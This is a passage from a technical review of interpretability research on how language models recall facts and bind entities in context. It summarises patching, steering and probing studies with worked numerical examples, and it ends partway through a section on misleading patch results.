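For the first stage, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at that token in GPT-2 XL lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The balance between MLPs and attention may differ in Qwen models, where Choe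 and colleagues found a larger role for early attention.

For the third stage, they converted the output of each attention layer at the final token in the same way and checked whether the model's answer ranked first in any of them. It did for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL. The figure fell to 30.2% when the final token couldn't attend to the subject and to 31.5% when it could attend only to the subject. When the answer ranked first in an attention output, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. Attention therefore selected one fact among many instead of just copying the most prominent one.

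The conversion to vocabulary rankings is approximate, especially in early layers. In the 30.2% of cases where the answer appeared without any direct reading of the subject, it may have come through other routes.

### Adding up the subject and the relation

In this account, the relation selects an attribute from the subject's vector. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found that the relation also contributes to the answer independently of the subject.

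Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's output adds a calculable amount to each logit, apart from a rescaling step. A head's output is also a sum over the tokens it reads, so they could split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation words. They found four kinds of contribution at the final token:

| Component | Source of its contribution | Logits it raises |
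|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Mostly the subject | Facts about the subject, often including irrelevant ones |
| Relation heads | Mostly the relation words | Many answers of the right type, such as countries |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both kinds, with the right answer favoured |
| MLP blocks | Not traced to particular tokens | Many answers of the right type |

A head counts as a subject head if the subject contributes on average over ten times as much as the relation words, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. Subject heads can promote the wrong fact. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

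No single contribution has to be enough. Chughtai and colleagues compare the process to a network that tests whether a number is divisible by six. The network adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if it is a multiple of three, and subtracts 1.5, so the total is positive only when both conditions hold.

Swapping the entity can't reveal the relation's share of the answer. Suppose a subject head adds 3 to the logits of "Austria" and "German" on the Vienna prompt, and a relation head adds 2 to every country:

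| | Austria | France | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head, Vienna | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for Vienna | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total after swapping in Paris | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The swap moves the logit difference between "France" and "Austria" from −3 to +3, which is a patching effect of 1. The effect would be the same without the relation head, because that head adds 2 to both countries before and after the swap. But without it, "Austria" and "German" would tie at 3. To measure the relation head's contribution, an experimenter has to change the relation, for example by using "People in Vienna speak" as the source prompt, and compare "Austria" with "German".

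The experiments on Pythia show the same limitation. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which they take as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject. A researcher who had only swapped subjects could have concluded that the heads contribute nothing. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize work on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, because measuring the difference between the two names' logits leaves out whatever makes the model answer with a name at all.

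Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The method also measures only what a component adds directly to the logits, not its effects through later components.

### Moving a question to another prompt

If the relation reaches the final prompt token before the subject does, then at some layers that token should hold the question but not yet the answer. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this by patching the whole vector at the final prompt token. They built 15 tasks in which a model must retrieve one item from a context, and ran them on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

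In one task, the base prompt might tell a story about Christopher, a vet in Valencia, and ask for the main character's name. The source prompt tells another story, set in Cusco, and asks for the city. The outcome in Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, depends on the layer:

| Layer patched at the final token | Answer | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Christopher | The base prompt's question and story |
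| 15 to 16 | Valencia | The source prompt's question and the base prompt's story |
| After 27 | Cusco | The source prompt's question and story |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. "Valencia" isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the patch can't have worked by carrying over a finished answer. At the best layer, the model gave this combined answer as accurately as it normally answers such questions. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests the vector holds the question's meaning rather than its position or wording.

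The combined answer reached at least 70% of the model's normal probability in 98 of the 106 model-task pairs they tested. They had excluded pairs in which the model's accuracy was 70% or lower. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models. They suggest that those models may process the question and retrieve the answer in overlapping layers, so there is no layer at which a patch separates the two.

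Variengien and Winsor think that much of the processing of the question happens before the sudden change between layers 14 and 15, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the final token. The sudden change doesn't mean that Pythia processes the question in one layer.

Their tasks include factual recall, where the relation serves as the question and the subject as the story. A patch can therefore fail to change the answer because both prompts ask the same question. Suppose an experimenter copies the vector at "of" from "Paris is in the country of" into the Vienna prompt at a middle layer. Both prompts ask for a country, so the model should still answer "Austria", and that result would not be evidence about whether the model represents Vienna. With "People in Paris speak" as the source prompt, the same patch should produce "German".

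Patched models also behave much as they would on a real prompt. Variengien and Winsor ran Pythia without a patch on prompts that joined the base story to the source question. Compared with these runs, the attention heads after request-patching gave on average 7% less attention to the right answer and contributed 11% less to its logit.

The patch also protected models from misleading text. Adding a sentence repeated in Russian that named a wrong city cut Pythia-12B's accuracy at finding the story's city to 15.5%. Patching in the final token's vector from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. The right city was still available at the story's tokens, and the clean question was enough for the later layers to retrieve it.

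### How the effective site moves with depth

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared the input tokens with the final token at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts were calendar arithmetic problems, such as "Two months from January is".

Haim and McNamee added a steering vector instead of copying an activation. To change January to February, they subtracted the average vector at "January" from the average vector at "February" in the same layer and added the difference at the month's token. At the final token, they added the difference between the average vectors for prompts with different answers, such as "March" and "April".

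Changing the input month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the final token worked in the last third. Changing the number of months also worked only in the earlier layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on the input and the answer both being months. Days of the week and hours on a clock gave similar results. Patching only the input token in a late layer, or only the final token in an early one, would therefore have little effect, even though the model uses both.

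Haim and McNamee's experiment and Variengien and Winsor's test for different things at the final token. This may explain why the split into two phases seems to exclude the middle layers in which Variengien and Winsor transferred a question. Haim and McNamee averaged over all prompts with the same answer, such as "Two months from January" and "One month from February", so their steering vector represents the answer and averages out the differences between questions. It could easily fail at a layer where the final token holds only the question.

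The type of intervention mattered as well as the site. When Haim and McNamee replaced a vector's direction but kept its length, the intervention still worked at the final token in late layers. At the input tokens, it was largely ineffective at every layer, including those where adding a steering vector had worked.

### Patching one connection

Blocking attention cuts a connection between two tokens in every head of a layer. Path patching is more selective. It replaces one component's output only in the input to a chosen later component, and all other components receive the original output.

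For example, suppose an attention head adds c to the answer's logit, and a later MLP block reads the head's output and takes a quarter of it away again:

y = c − c/4

Let c be 4 in the base run and 0 in the source run.

| Where the patch replaces c | Calculation | y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4 − 1 | 3 | – |
| Everywhere (ordinary patching) | 0 − 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Only in the direct path to the logit | 0 − 1 | −1 | −4 |
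| Only as the MLP block receives it | 4 − 0 | 4 | +1 |

Ordinary patching measures the head's net effect. Path patching separates the 4 that the head contributes from the 1 that the MLP block removes, so it can reveal a component whose effect a later component partly cancels.

Variengien and Winsor used path patching to measure how much each component of Pythia-2.8B contributed directly to the right answer to a question about a story. For each prompt, they listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total. Two prompts shared only 18% of these components on average. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so most of the variation came from differences between prompts rather than measurement noise. Some heads helped with questions about the city only when the city had a particular name, such as "Valencia".

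The question thus moves to the final token at similar layers in different prompts, but different components then retrieve the answer. A head that works only for Valencia would look unimportant if its effect were averaged over many cities. Variengien and Winsor's measure also misses components that raise the score of every character's name equally, much as an entity swap misses relation heads.

### Keeping separate scores for separate tokens

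Averaging over token positions can also hide a component. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) examined automatic searches for circuits, the sets of components and connections that perform a task. Researchers who traced circuits by hand had often treated positions separately, for example when studying the attention heads that track objects in boxes, but automatic methods usually summed each connection's scores over all the tokens.

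Patching every connection separately is expensive. GPT-2 small has nearly 600,000 of them on a sentence like the one about Anna and Tom, counting each position separately. Automatic searches therefore often estimate the effect of each patch:

effect ≈ (source output − base output) · gradient

The gradient measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the receiving component's input. With invented scores for two connections, adding up over tokens goes wrong as follows:

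| Connection | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −60 | −40 | 0 |
| B | +10 | +10 | +10 | 30 |

Connection A has by far the largest effect at every token, but its positive and negative scores cancel, so the search ranks it below B. Adding up absolute values would give A a score of 200 and rank it above B. But a third connection that scored only 15 at each of 20 tokens would then get 300 and outrank A.

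Haklay and colleagues found both problems in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They ranked the connections once with cancellation and once without, and 17.1% of the connections in the top 1% differed between the rankings. When they applied a single ranking method to different samples of the data, only 3.9% differed. For connections with many small effects, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their own method scores each connection separately at each position. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the circuits it found matched the full model's behaviour about as well as the older method's, with far fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include a connection at every token or not at all. The result still shows that the model doesn't need most of these copies of a connection at different tokens.

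When prompts differ in length, their token positions again don't line up. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans with the same roles, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another, and add up the scores within each span. If "Vie" and "nna" formed one span, positive and negative scores at the two tokens could still cancel out.

The choice of spans affected their results. In the task about years, a language model that divided the prompts without further guidance put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes than those from a human-designed division, which separated the century from the last two digits. When the language model was given information about which tokens most affected the prediction, it made the same split, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

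### Queries, keys and values

When an attention head at "of" attends to "nna", an experimenter can separately patch the query at "of", the key at "nna" and the value at "nna" (the information the head passes on). Blocking attention can't show which of these carried the relevant difference, because it just sets the attention weight to zero. Haklay and colleagues score each part separately by recomputing the head's output with only that part swapped.

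*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) shows that different parts of a model can matter at different tokens. The paper uses pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George. The main model, ALBERT, fills in a masked word and attends in both directions, so the final word can affect earlier positions.

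Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped queries, keys, values and whole head outputs between the two sentences. Swapping the value in head 11 at layer 6, at the word that differed, had a significant effect, which suggests that the head passes information from that word to other tokens. Other heads then brought information to the two names. At the final layer, swapping the keys of head 60 at the names changed the prediction, apparently because those keys helped determine which name the masked position attended to. Patching only values would have missed this last step. Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that their swaps, made one at a time, can also miss heads that duplicate one another.

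Changing attention weights alone doesn't always reproduce the full effect of patching the final token. Variengien and Winsor fixed the weights that every head in Pythia-2.8B gave to the story, using weights from a prompt with the same story but a second question, without replacing the vector at the final token. The model gave the answer to the second question a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request-patching. The heads' direct contributions were about as large as on a prompt that actually asked the second question, but those of the MLP blocks were 26% smaller. Variengien and Winsor suggest that late MLP blocks could still use information about the original question at the final token to counteract an answer that didn't fit it, but they did not test this explanation.

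## Objects in boxes and other facts stated in the prompt

A model can learn during training that Vienna is in Austria, but it has to get a fact like "the apple is in Box 1" from the prompt. It then has to keep track of which object goes with which box, which researchers call binding. The model might store the link at "apple", at "1" or at a later token. The link might also consist of a match between two tokens, in which case neither token holds it alone.

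### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts that place two people in different capitals. If the prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model should answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in. Each name and country was a single token, and the main model was LLaMA 30B.

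Their intervention site was wider than usual. For a country, they replaced the vectors at its token in every layer. For a person, they also replaced the vectors at the next token, because both tokens carried information about the link. They froze the vectors at later tokens in the statement, so a patch at "Alice" could not alter those at "France" or "Bob". The experiment therefore tests what information the model uses from these tokens when it answers, but not how it computed their vectors.

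Suppose the source prompt says that Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dan in the capital of Italy. Patching from its first sentence into the first sentence of the base prompt gives the following pattern:

| Patch | Person in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Alice | Paris |
| "Japan" replaces "France" | Alice | Tokyo |
| "Carol" replaces "Alice" | Carol | Paris |
| Both | Carol | Tokyo |

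After both replacements, a question about Alice gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate answers.

The link survives each of these swaps. Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a binding ID. "Japan" comes from the first pair of its own prompt, so its vector already has the tag that matches "Alice". They propose that the model simply adds the tag to the vector:

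vector at entity e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

Here f(e) identifies the entity and b(k) is the tag. Countries have a similar formula with their own vectors. To change the link without changing the names, an experimenter has to swap the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that differences between individual names or countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at one member of the first pair and subtracted it at the corresponding member of the second.

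| Tags exchanged between | Answers that still match the prompt, first person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| The two people | 0% | 1% |
| The countries and the people | 97% | 99% |

Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the direction of the change matters.

The last row shows that patching several sites together can hide an effect. When a model has redundant copies of a fact, patching one copy does nothing, and changing the answer requires patching enough of them. Here, changing the tags on one side reverses the answers, but changing them on both sides restores the match. An experimenter who only patched the two sides together would find no effect and might conclude that neither token matters.

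The tags don't depend on token position. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of the two names by altering the positional encoding, and the answers hardly changed, even when the positions were fully swapped. The tags also work across tasks. On prompts with three pairs, the researchers erased the tags and added new ones. Accuracy was 88% with tags estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from prompts about favourite foods, and 71% with tags from prompts about coloured shapes. With no new tags, it was about 30%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

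Two exceptions show that the right place to intervene depends on the format. When the attribute was a biography about a sentence long, patching only its first token did not transfer it, although patching the person still worked. On multiple-choice questions that listed the options first, a different model, Tulu 13B, seemed to store the link between label and option directly. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option (such as "ative" in "Negative") and the white space after it from a prompt with the labels exchanged almost completely reversed which label the model chose. The text at those positions was the same in both prompts, so the vectors must have included information about the preceding label.

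### A direction for order

If the tags number the pairs, the activations might contain a direction along which this number increases. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for such a direction using prompts about seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ... Box Z contains the". They intervened at the box's label in the question (the second "Z"), whereas Feng and Steinhardt had intervened in the statement.

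Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at this token from 1,000 prompts and applied PCA to them. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along the first PCA direction in the order in which the prompt mentioned them. The researchers then moved the first box's vector along this direction in layer 8, where the effect was strongest:

x ← x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

B gives the vector's coordinates in the ordering subspace, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps and α scales the edit. One step should make the model name the second box's contents, two steps the third's, and so on. For the coffee prompt, the results were:

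| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

In the three such prompts the paper lists, 15 of the 18 edits gave the predicted object. Dai and colleagues say the other three missed because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one. Across the full dataset, the most common answer after three steps was the fourth object, as predicted.

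The formula also enlarges the vector's existing coordinates in the subspace, which could disturb the model in other ways. But the researchers got similar results when they instead added the average difference between the first box's vector and a later box's.

The direction represents order of mention rather than the token's position. Putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list changes every token's position but not the order, and the coordinate along this direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. The direction does not represent the relation between object and box either, because the ordering remained when the prompt stated only that the apple was somewhere and that Box E was elsewhere. The model thus seems to number things whether or not the text links them, and to use the numbers when answering a question about how they are linked.

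A single direction may not be enough when one box contains several objects. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui tested this case in a short 2025 follow-up with the same title. A regression needed more than 20 directions to recover all the objects' places in the order from the box's vector, whereas one direction is nearly enough when each box has one object. Patching only the first direction would then change only part of the information about order. The follow-up only read the vectors and did not intervene on the larger subspace. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a subspace for pairs of an entity and a relation. Steering within it changed the model's answers, even when the researchers altered the surrounding text.

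### Looking back from the question

The model still has to connect the tags in the statement with the numbers in the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

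They call the mechanism a lookback, and it uses two copies of the same information. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside the content to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later token. An attention head at the later token matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to that token.

The model answers the question with two lookbacks. At the word "coffee", it stores an address and a payload. The address holds the numbers of the character and the object (both second), and the payload holds the number of the drink (also second). The question supplies pointers to Carla and the cup, which the first lookback uses to retrieve "second drink". The second lookback uses this number as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

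To separate the pointer from the word, Prakash and colleagues used a source story that mentions Carla and her cup first and gives everyone new drinks. Carla's cup now contains tea. At the final prompt token, the effect of a patch depends on the layer:

| Layers patched at the final prompt token | Answer | What the patch carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
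| After 56 | Tea | The source story's answer |

"Beer" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the earlier patch must have carried something other than a finished answer. The later patch produced the source story's answer in all 80 cases tested. The second lookback therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56.

Patching other tokens changed the answer at earlier layers. At layers 33 to 38, the model named the wrong drink when the researchers replaced the vector at each drink's token with the vector for the same drink from a story with the sentences in the opposite order, as the account predicts. At layers 20 to 34, patching the characters and objects with their order reversed had the same effect, but only when the researchers froze the vectors at the drinks. Without the freeze, the patch changes both the address and the pointer, and the two still match. Feng and Steinhardt found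 the same cancellation when they exchanged all the tags.

Prakash and colleagues saw a mismatch of this kind when they added a sentence about whether one character could see the other. They patched activations from a prompt where she could see the other character into a prompt where she couldn't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, the answer changed only when they patched both sites together.

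They propose that one patch updates only the address and the other only the pointer. The success of the combined patch is weak evidence for this, because if the two prompts differ only in visibility, the patch replaces nearly everything that could differ between them. The gap is more informative, because a researcher who searched each site separately would have found eight layers where the information seemed to be missing.

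### Several signals at the final token

Stories with two characters can't show how a model handles entities mentioned in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order of mention was no longer enough to explain the model's answers. They patched the whole vector at the final prompt token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the information for retrieval builds up at that token in layers 16 to 18.

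They designed prompts in which each possible signal leads to a different answer. In the base prompt, the facts are "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, the facts are "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Ann loves.

| Signal in the patched vector | What it picks out | Answer after the patch |
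|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| None of these | – | Tea |

When the positional signal pointed to the beginning or end of a 20-group list, it determined the answer almost by itself. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the signal was still present there but less precise.

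The other two signals, lexical and reflexive, helped in the middle. The model relied mostly on the lexical signal when the answer was the last item in its group and on the reflexive signal when it was the first. This is because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", so the model can't find "Tim" by searching for a token that already mentions tea.

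Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive signal was just the finished answer by changing the source answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the base prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer to a word in the text, which fails if the word is absent.

They combined the three signals into a formula for the score of each group i:

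score(i) = positional weight × bell curve centred on group P + lexical weight if i = L + reflexive weight if i = R

P, L and R are the groups that the three signals pick out. The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 means identical probabilities. A model that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by assigning every group the same probability.

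The comparison with 0.44 overstates the importance of the extra signals, because much of the gain comes from blurring the position. A blurred position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The 0.95 also applies to probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of P, L and R, so the formula may predict single answers less well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the mixture of signals in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

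This helps explain why earlier studies found mainly a positional signal. In a prompt with two groups, each group is either first or last, where the positional signal is strongest. A successful patch at the final token of such a prompt is weak evidence of how the model retrieves the tenth item of twenty.

### When the contents change

In all the prompts above, the facts stay fixed once stated. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead studied prompts that describe seven boxes and then change their contents, with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the". Most of their experiments used CodeLlama-13B.

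A model could update a record of all the boxes as it processes the prompt. To look for such a record, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the final prompt token ("the"). One set of probes predicted which box, if any, each object was in. For objects mentioned in the prompt, their accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and their accuracy reached nearly 0.9.

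The 0.9 score is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answers "absent" scores 0.88 when a prompt mentions eight objects and one is in the queried box. Tang and colleagues report that these probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they listed as present were there. Probes at the box labels in the earlier sentences, trained to give a box's contents up to that point, did much worse on these two measures, at 29% and 13% respectively. So the contents of the queried box are easier to read at the final token than at the earlier labels, but the final-token probes still make many mistakes.

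Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant changes in parallel once it has identified which box the question is about. If it instead processed the changes one by one in successive layers at the final token, probes for a box's earlier contents should work best in earlier layers, but they didn't.

These probes test only what a linear classifier can read at the chosen tokens, so they can't rule out a record that is spread over many tokens or stored in a more complicated form. CodeLlama is also bad at the task. With one change to the queried box, it listed the full contents correctly in only 12.6% of cases, even after the researchers excluded empty boxes. They found the same pattern of probe results in Llama-3.1-70B, but they used a prompt format in which it answered only 28.8% of one-change prompts correctly, compared with 91.3% when the prompt included two worked examples.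 The probe results might be different for a model that keeps a full record. For the experiments on single changes, Tang and colleagues used prompts on which CodeLlama's first predicted object was correct.

### Four groups of attention heads

For "Put the watch into Box 1", Tang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that bring "watch" to the answer. They found four groups, which matched those that earlier work had described for boxes whose contents don't change. In order of operation, they are:

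| Group | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | "1" in the Put sentence, early layers | The rest of the phrase | Collects the object's place in the order |
| C | "1" in the question, middle layers | The earlier "1" | Brings that place to the question |
| B | Final prompt token, middle layers | "1" in the question | Passes the place to group A |
| A | Final prompt token, late layers | "watch" | Raises the logit of "watch" |

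The information thus passes through the label in the Put sentence, the label in the question and the final token before it affects the answer. This information is mostly the object's number, which group A uses to find the word.

The model processes the opening description of the boxes in the same four steps, but with partly different heads. Groups A and B overlapped considerably between the description and the Put sentence, while groups C and D hardly did. Group D contained 10 heads for the description and 21 for the Put sentence. Yet substituting one version of a group for the other worked best for group D. The two versions of group D therefore seem to do the same job with different heads, and a low overlap in heads is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

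The subspaces matched more closely than the heads did. Tang and colleagues trained a subspace at the final token to switch the answer from one object in the opening description to another. This subspace worked equally well on objects from Put sentences, and a subspace trained on Put sentences also worked on the description.

### The "remove" tag

Removing an object is harder to study, because the model should then not mention it. Tang and colleagues first compared prompts with and without a Remove sentence. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's logit by less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question didn't ask about.

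They suspected that the model marks the object as removed. To find the mark, they trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes worked well at both "jar" and "2" in the early layers, and somewhat better at "2".

The next step was to erase the mark. Tang and colleagues projected the vector onto the directions that the probe ignores, which removes everything the probe uses and leaves the rest. An intervention counted as a success if the model named the removed object again and still named the others in the box. They also tried to transfer the mark with an interchange intervention designed to make the model remove a different object:

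| Intervention in the Remove sentence | Result in CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|
| Erase the mark at the object ("jar"), one layer | Works in early layers, best at layer 3 |
| Erase it at the box label ("2"), one layer | Fails at every layer |
| Erase it at the label from the first layer up to any layer, or from any layer to the last | Fails |
| Reverse the mark at the label, or strengthen "exists" there | Fails |
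| Swap in the whole sentence's vectors from a source prompt | Redirects the removal in about 15% of cases at best |

The researchers tried intervening at the label in each layer individually and in long runs of layers, so the failures there can't simply come from picking the wrong layer. Pushing the vector in the opposite direction also failed, so the intervention wasn't just too weak. The method can work at a box label, since erasing the "exists" mark at the label of a Put sentence in a few early layers stopped the model from naming the new object and left the others in place.

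The model also doesn't seem to keep two interchangeable copies of the mark. If the copy at "2" were enough, erasing the one at "jar" would not have brought the jar back into the answer. An early change at "jar" can also alter what "2" later picks up from it, but direct interventions at "2" had no effect, so the change must reach the answer by some other route. Linear erasure can't rule out the remaining possibility, that the label carries the mark in a form the probe doesn't capture.

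The interchange intervention tested whether the Remove sentence passes on the object's number, as the heads in the table do for a Put sentence. If it did, patching in the sentence from a prompt that removes a differently numbered object should make the model drop the object with that number. Patching the whole sentence worked poorly, and patching only the object, the label or the full stop worked even less well, so order of mention can't be the main signal. Tang and colleagues have not identified the heads that carry the mark to the answer.

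Moving an object combines Remove and Put. For the old box, erasing the mark works only at the object, as with Remove. For the new box, erasing the "exists" mark works at the label, as with Put.

### Errors that follow from a mark on the object

A mark at "jar" does not say which box the jar has left. The model should therefore treat a removed object as gone from every box. The original prompts could not reveal this, because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new prompts for each of three situations where it would cause an error, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

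| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the mark at the object in the best layer brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures. For the peach, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. The correct answer there depends on the second event overriding the first, and erasing a mark doesn't give the model the order of events. Llama-3.1-70B rarely made this mistake, so it must use the order in some way that a mark on the object alone doesn't explain.

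The successful predictions are stronger evidence for the mark than the probes are. The probes were more accurate at the label, so a researcher who relied on them would have intervened there and found no effect.

### Predicting a patch from two words

Feng and Steinhardt's formula adds a tag to an entity. This works when each entity has its own token, but it fails if one vector has to hold several pairs. Ann with tag 1 plus Pete with tag 2 gives the same sum as Ann with tag 2 plus Pete with tag 1. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests an older proposal that avoids the problem by multiplying instead of adding. In this account, a word is a filler, its place in the sentence is a role, and the vector is a sum over all the pairs:

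h ≈ W · vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + ...) + b

Each f is a vector for a filler and each r is a vector for a role. The product frᵀ is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, and vec flattens the table into one long vector. Training fits the filler and role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b to the model's activations.

With invented numbers, let the role vectors be (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Let "actor" be (3, 1), "linguist" (2, 5) and "student" (4, 0). The tables for two sentences are then:

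| Sentence | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the student | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
| The linguist will see the student | 2, 5 | 4, 0 |
| Difference | −1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Only the subject's column changes. The rest of the sentence and the constant b cancel, which leaves:

h(linguist) − h(actor) = W · vec((f(linguist) − f(actor)) · r(subject)ᵀ)

The formula uses the role and the two fillers to predict the difference between the two prompts' vectors. An experimenter who has the vector from one prompt can therefore construct the other prompt's vector without running the model on that prompt. W can spread the difference over many entries of the activation vector, so the representation can be distributed even though the table is tidy.

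The paper fitted the formula separately at each layer of three models. It then compared patches that used constructed vectors with ordinary patches, across all layers and 14 token positions. The prompts were again about who saw whom, and the score was how far the patch moved the model towards the source prompt's answer:

| Model | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
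| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The constructed patches also reproduced the shift of the effective site from the subject to the final token. However, the researchers fitted the formula to each layer's activations, so it doesn't explain why the site moves.

These scores also don't show that the model multiplies fillers by roles. If it instead added up separate, unrelated vectors for each combination, such as "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", replacing one subject with another would still produce a constant difference, and the constructed patch would work just as well. The two accounts differ on combinations missing from the training data. Multiplication can build "linguist as object" from the word "linguist", seen only as a subject, and the object role, seen with other words, but unrelated vectors can't. In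 a separate exploratory experiment, the fitted formula generalised to combinations left out of training, which favours multiplication. All the language prompts used a fixed order of subject, verb and object, so the result doesn't yet cover sentences whose roles vary, or boxes whose contents change.

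## When a patch works at a site the model may not use

If a patch fails, an experimenter can try more sites or train a better subspace. Both make misleading successes more likely, because patching a site can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that site to compute it.

### Two numbers and a diagonal

Suppose an MLP block holds two numbers, one disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected number is −1 for Vienna and +1 for Paris, but no later layer uses it. The dormant number would affect the answer if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every prompt. The model gets the country by another route, which contributes −1 on the Vienna prompt. The model adds twice the dormant number to this contribution, then answers "Austria" if the total is negative or "France" if it is positive.

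| What the patch copies from the Paris run | Disconnected | Dormant | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | Austria |
| The disconnected number | 1 | 0 | −1 | Austria |
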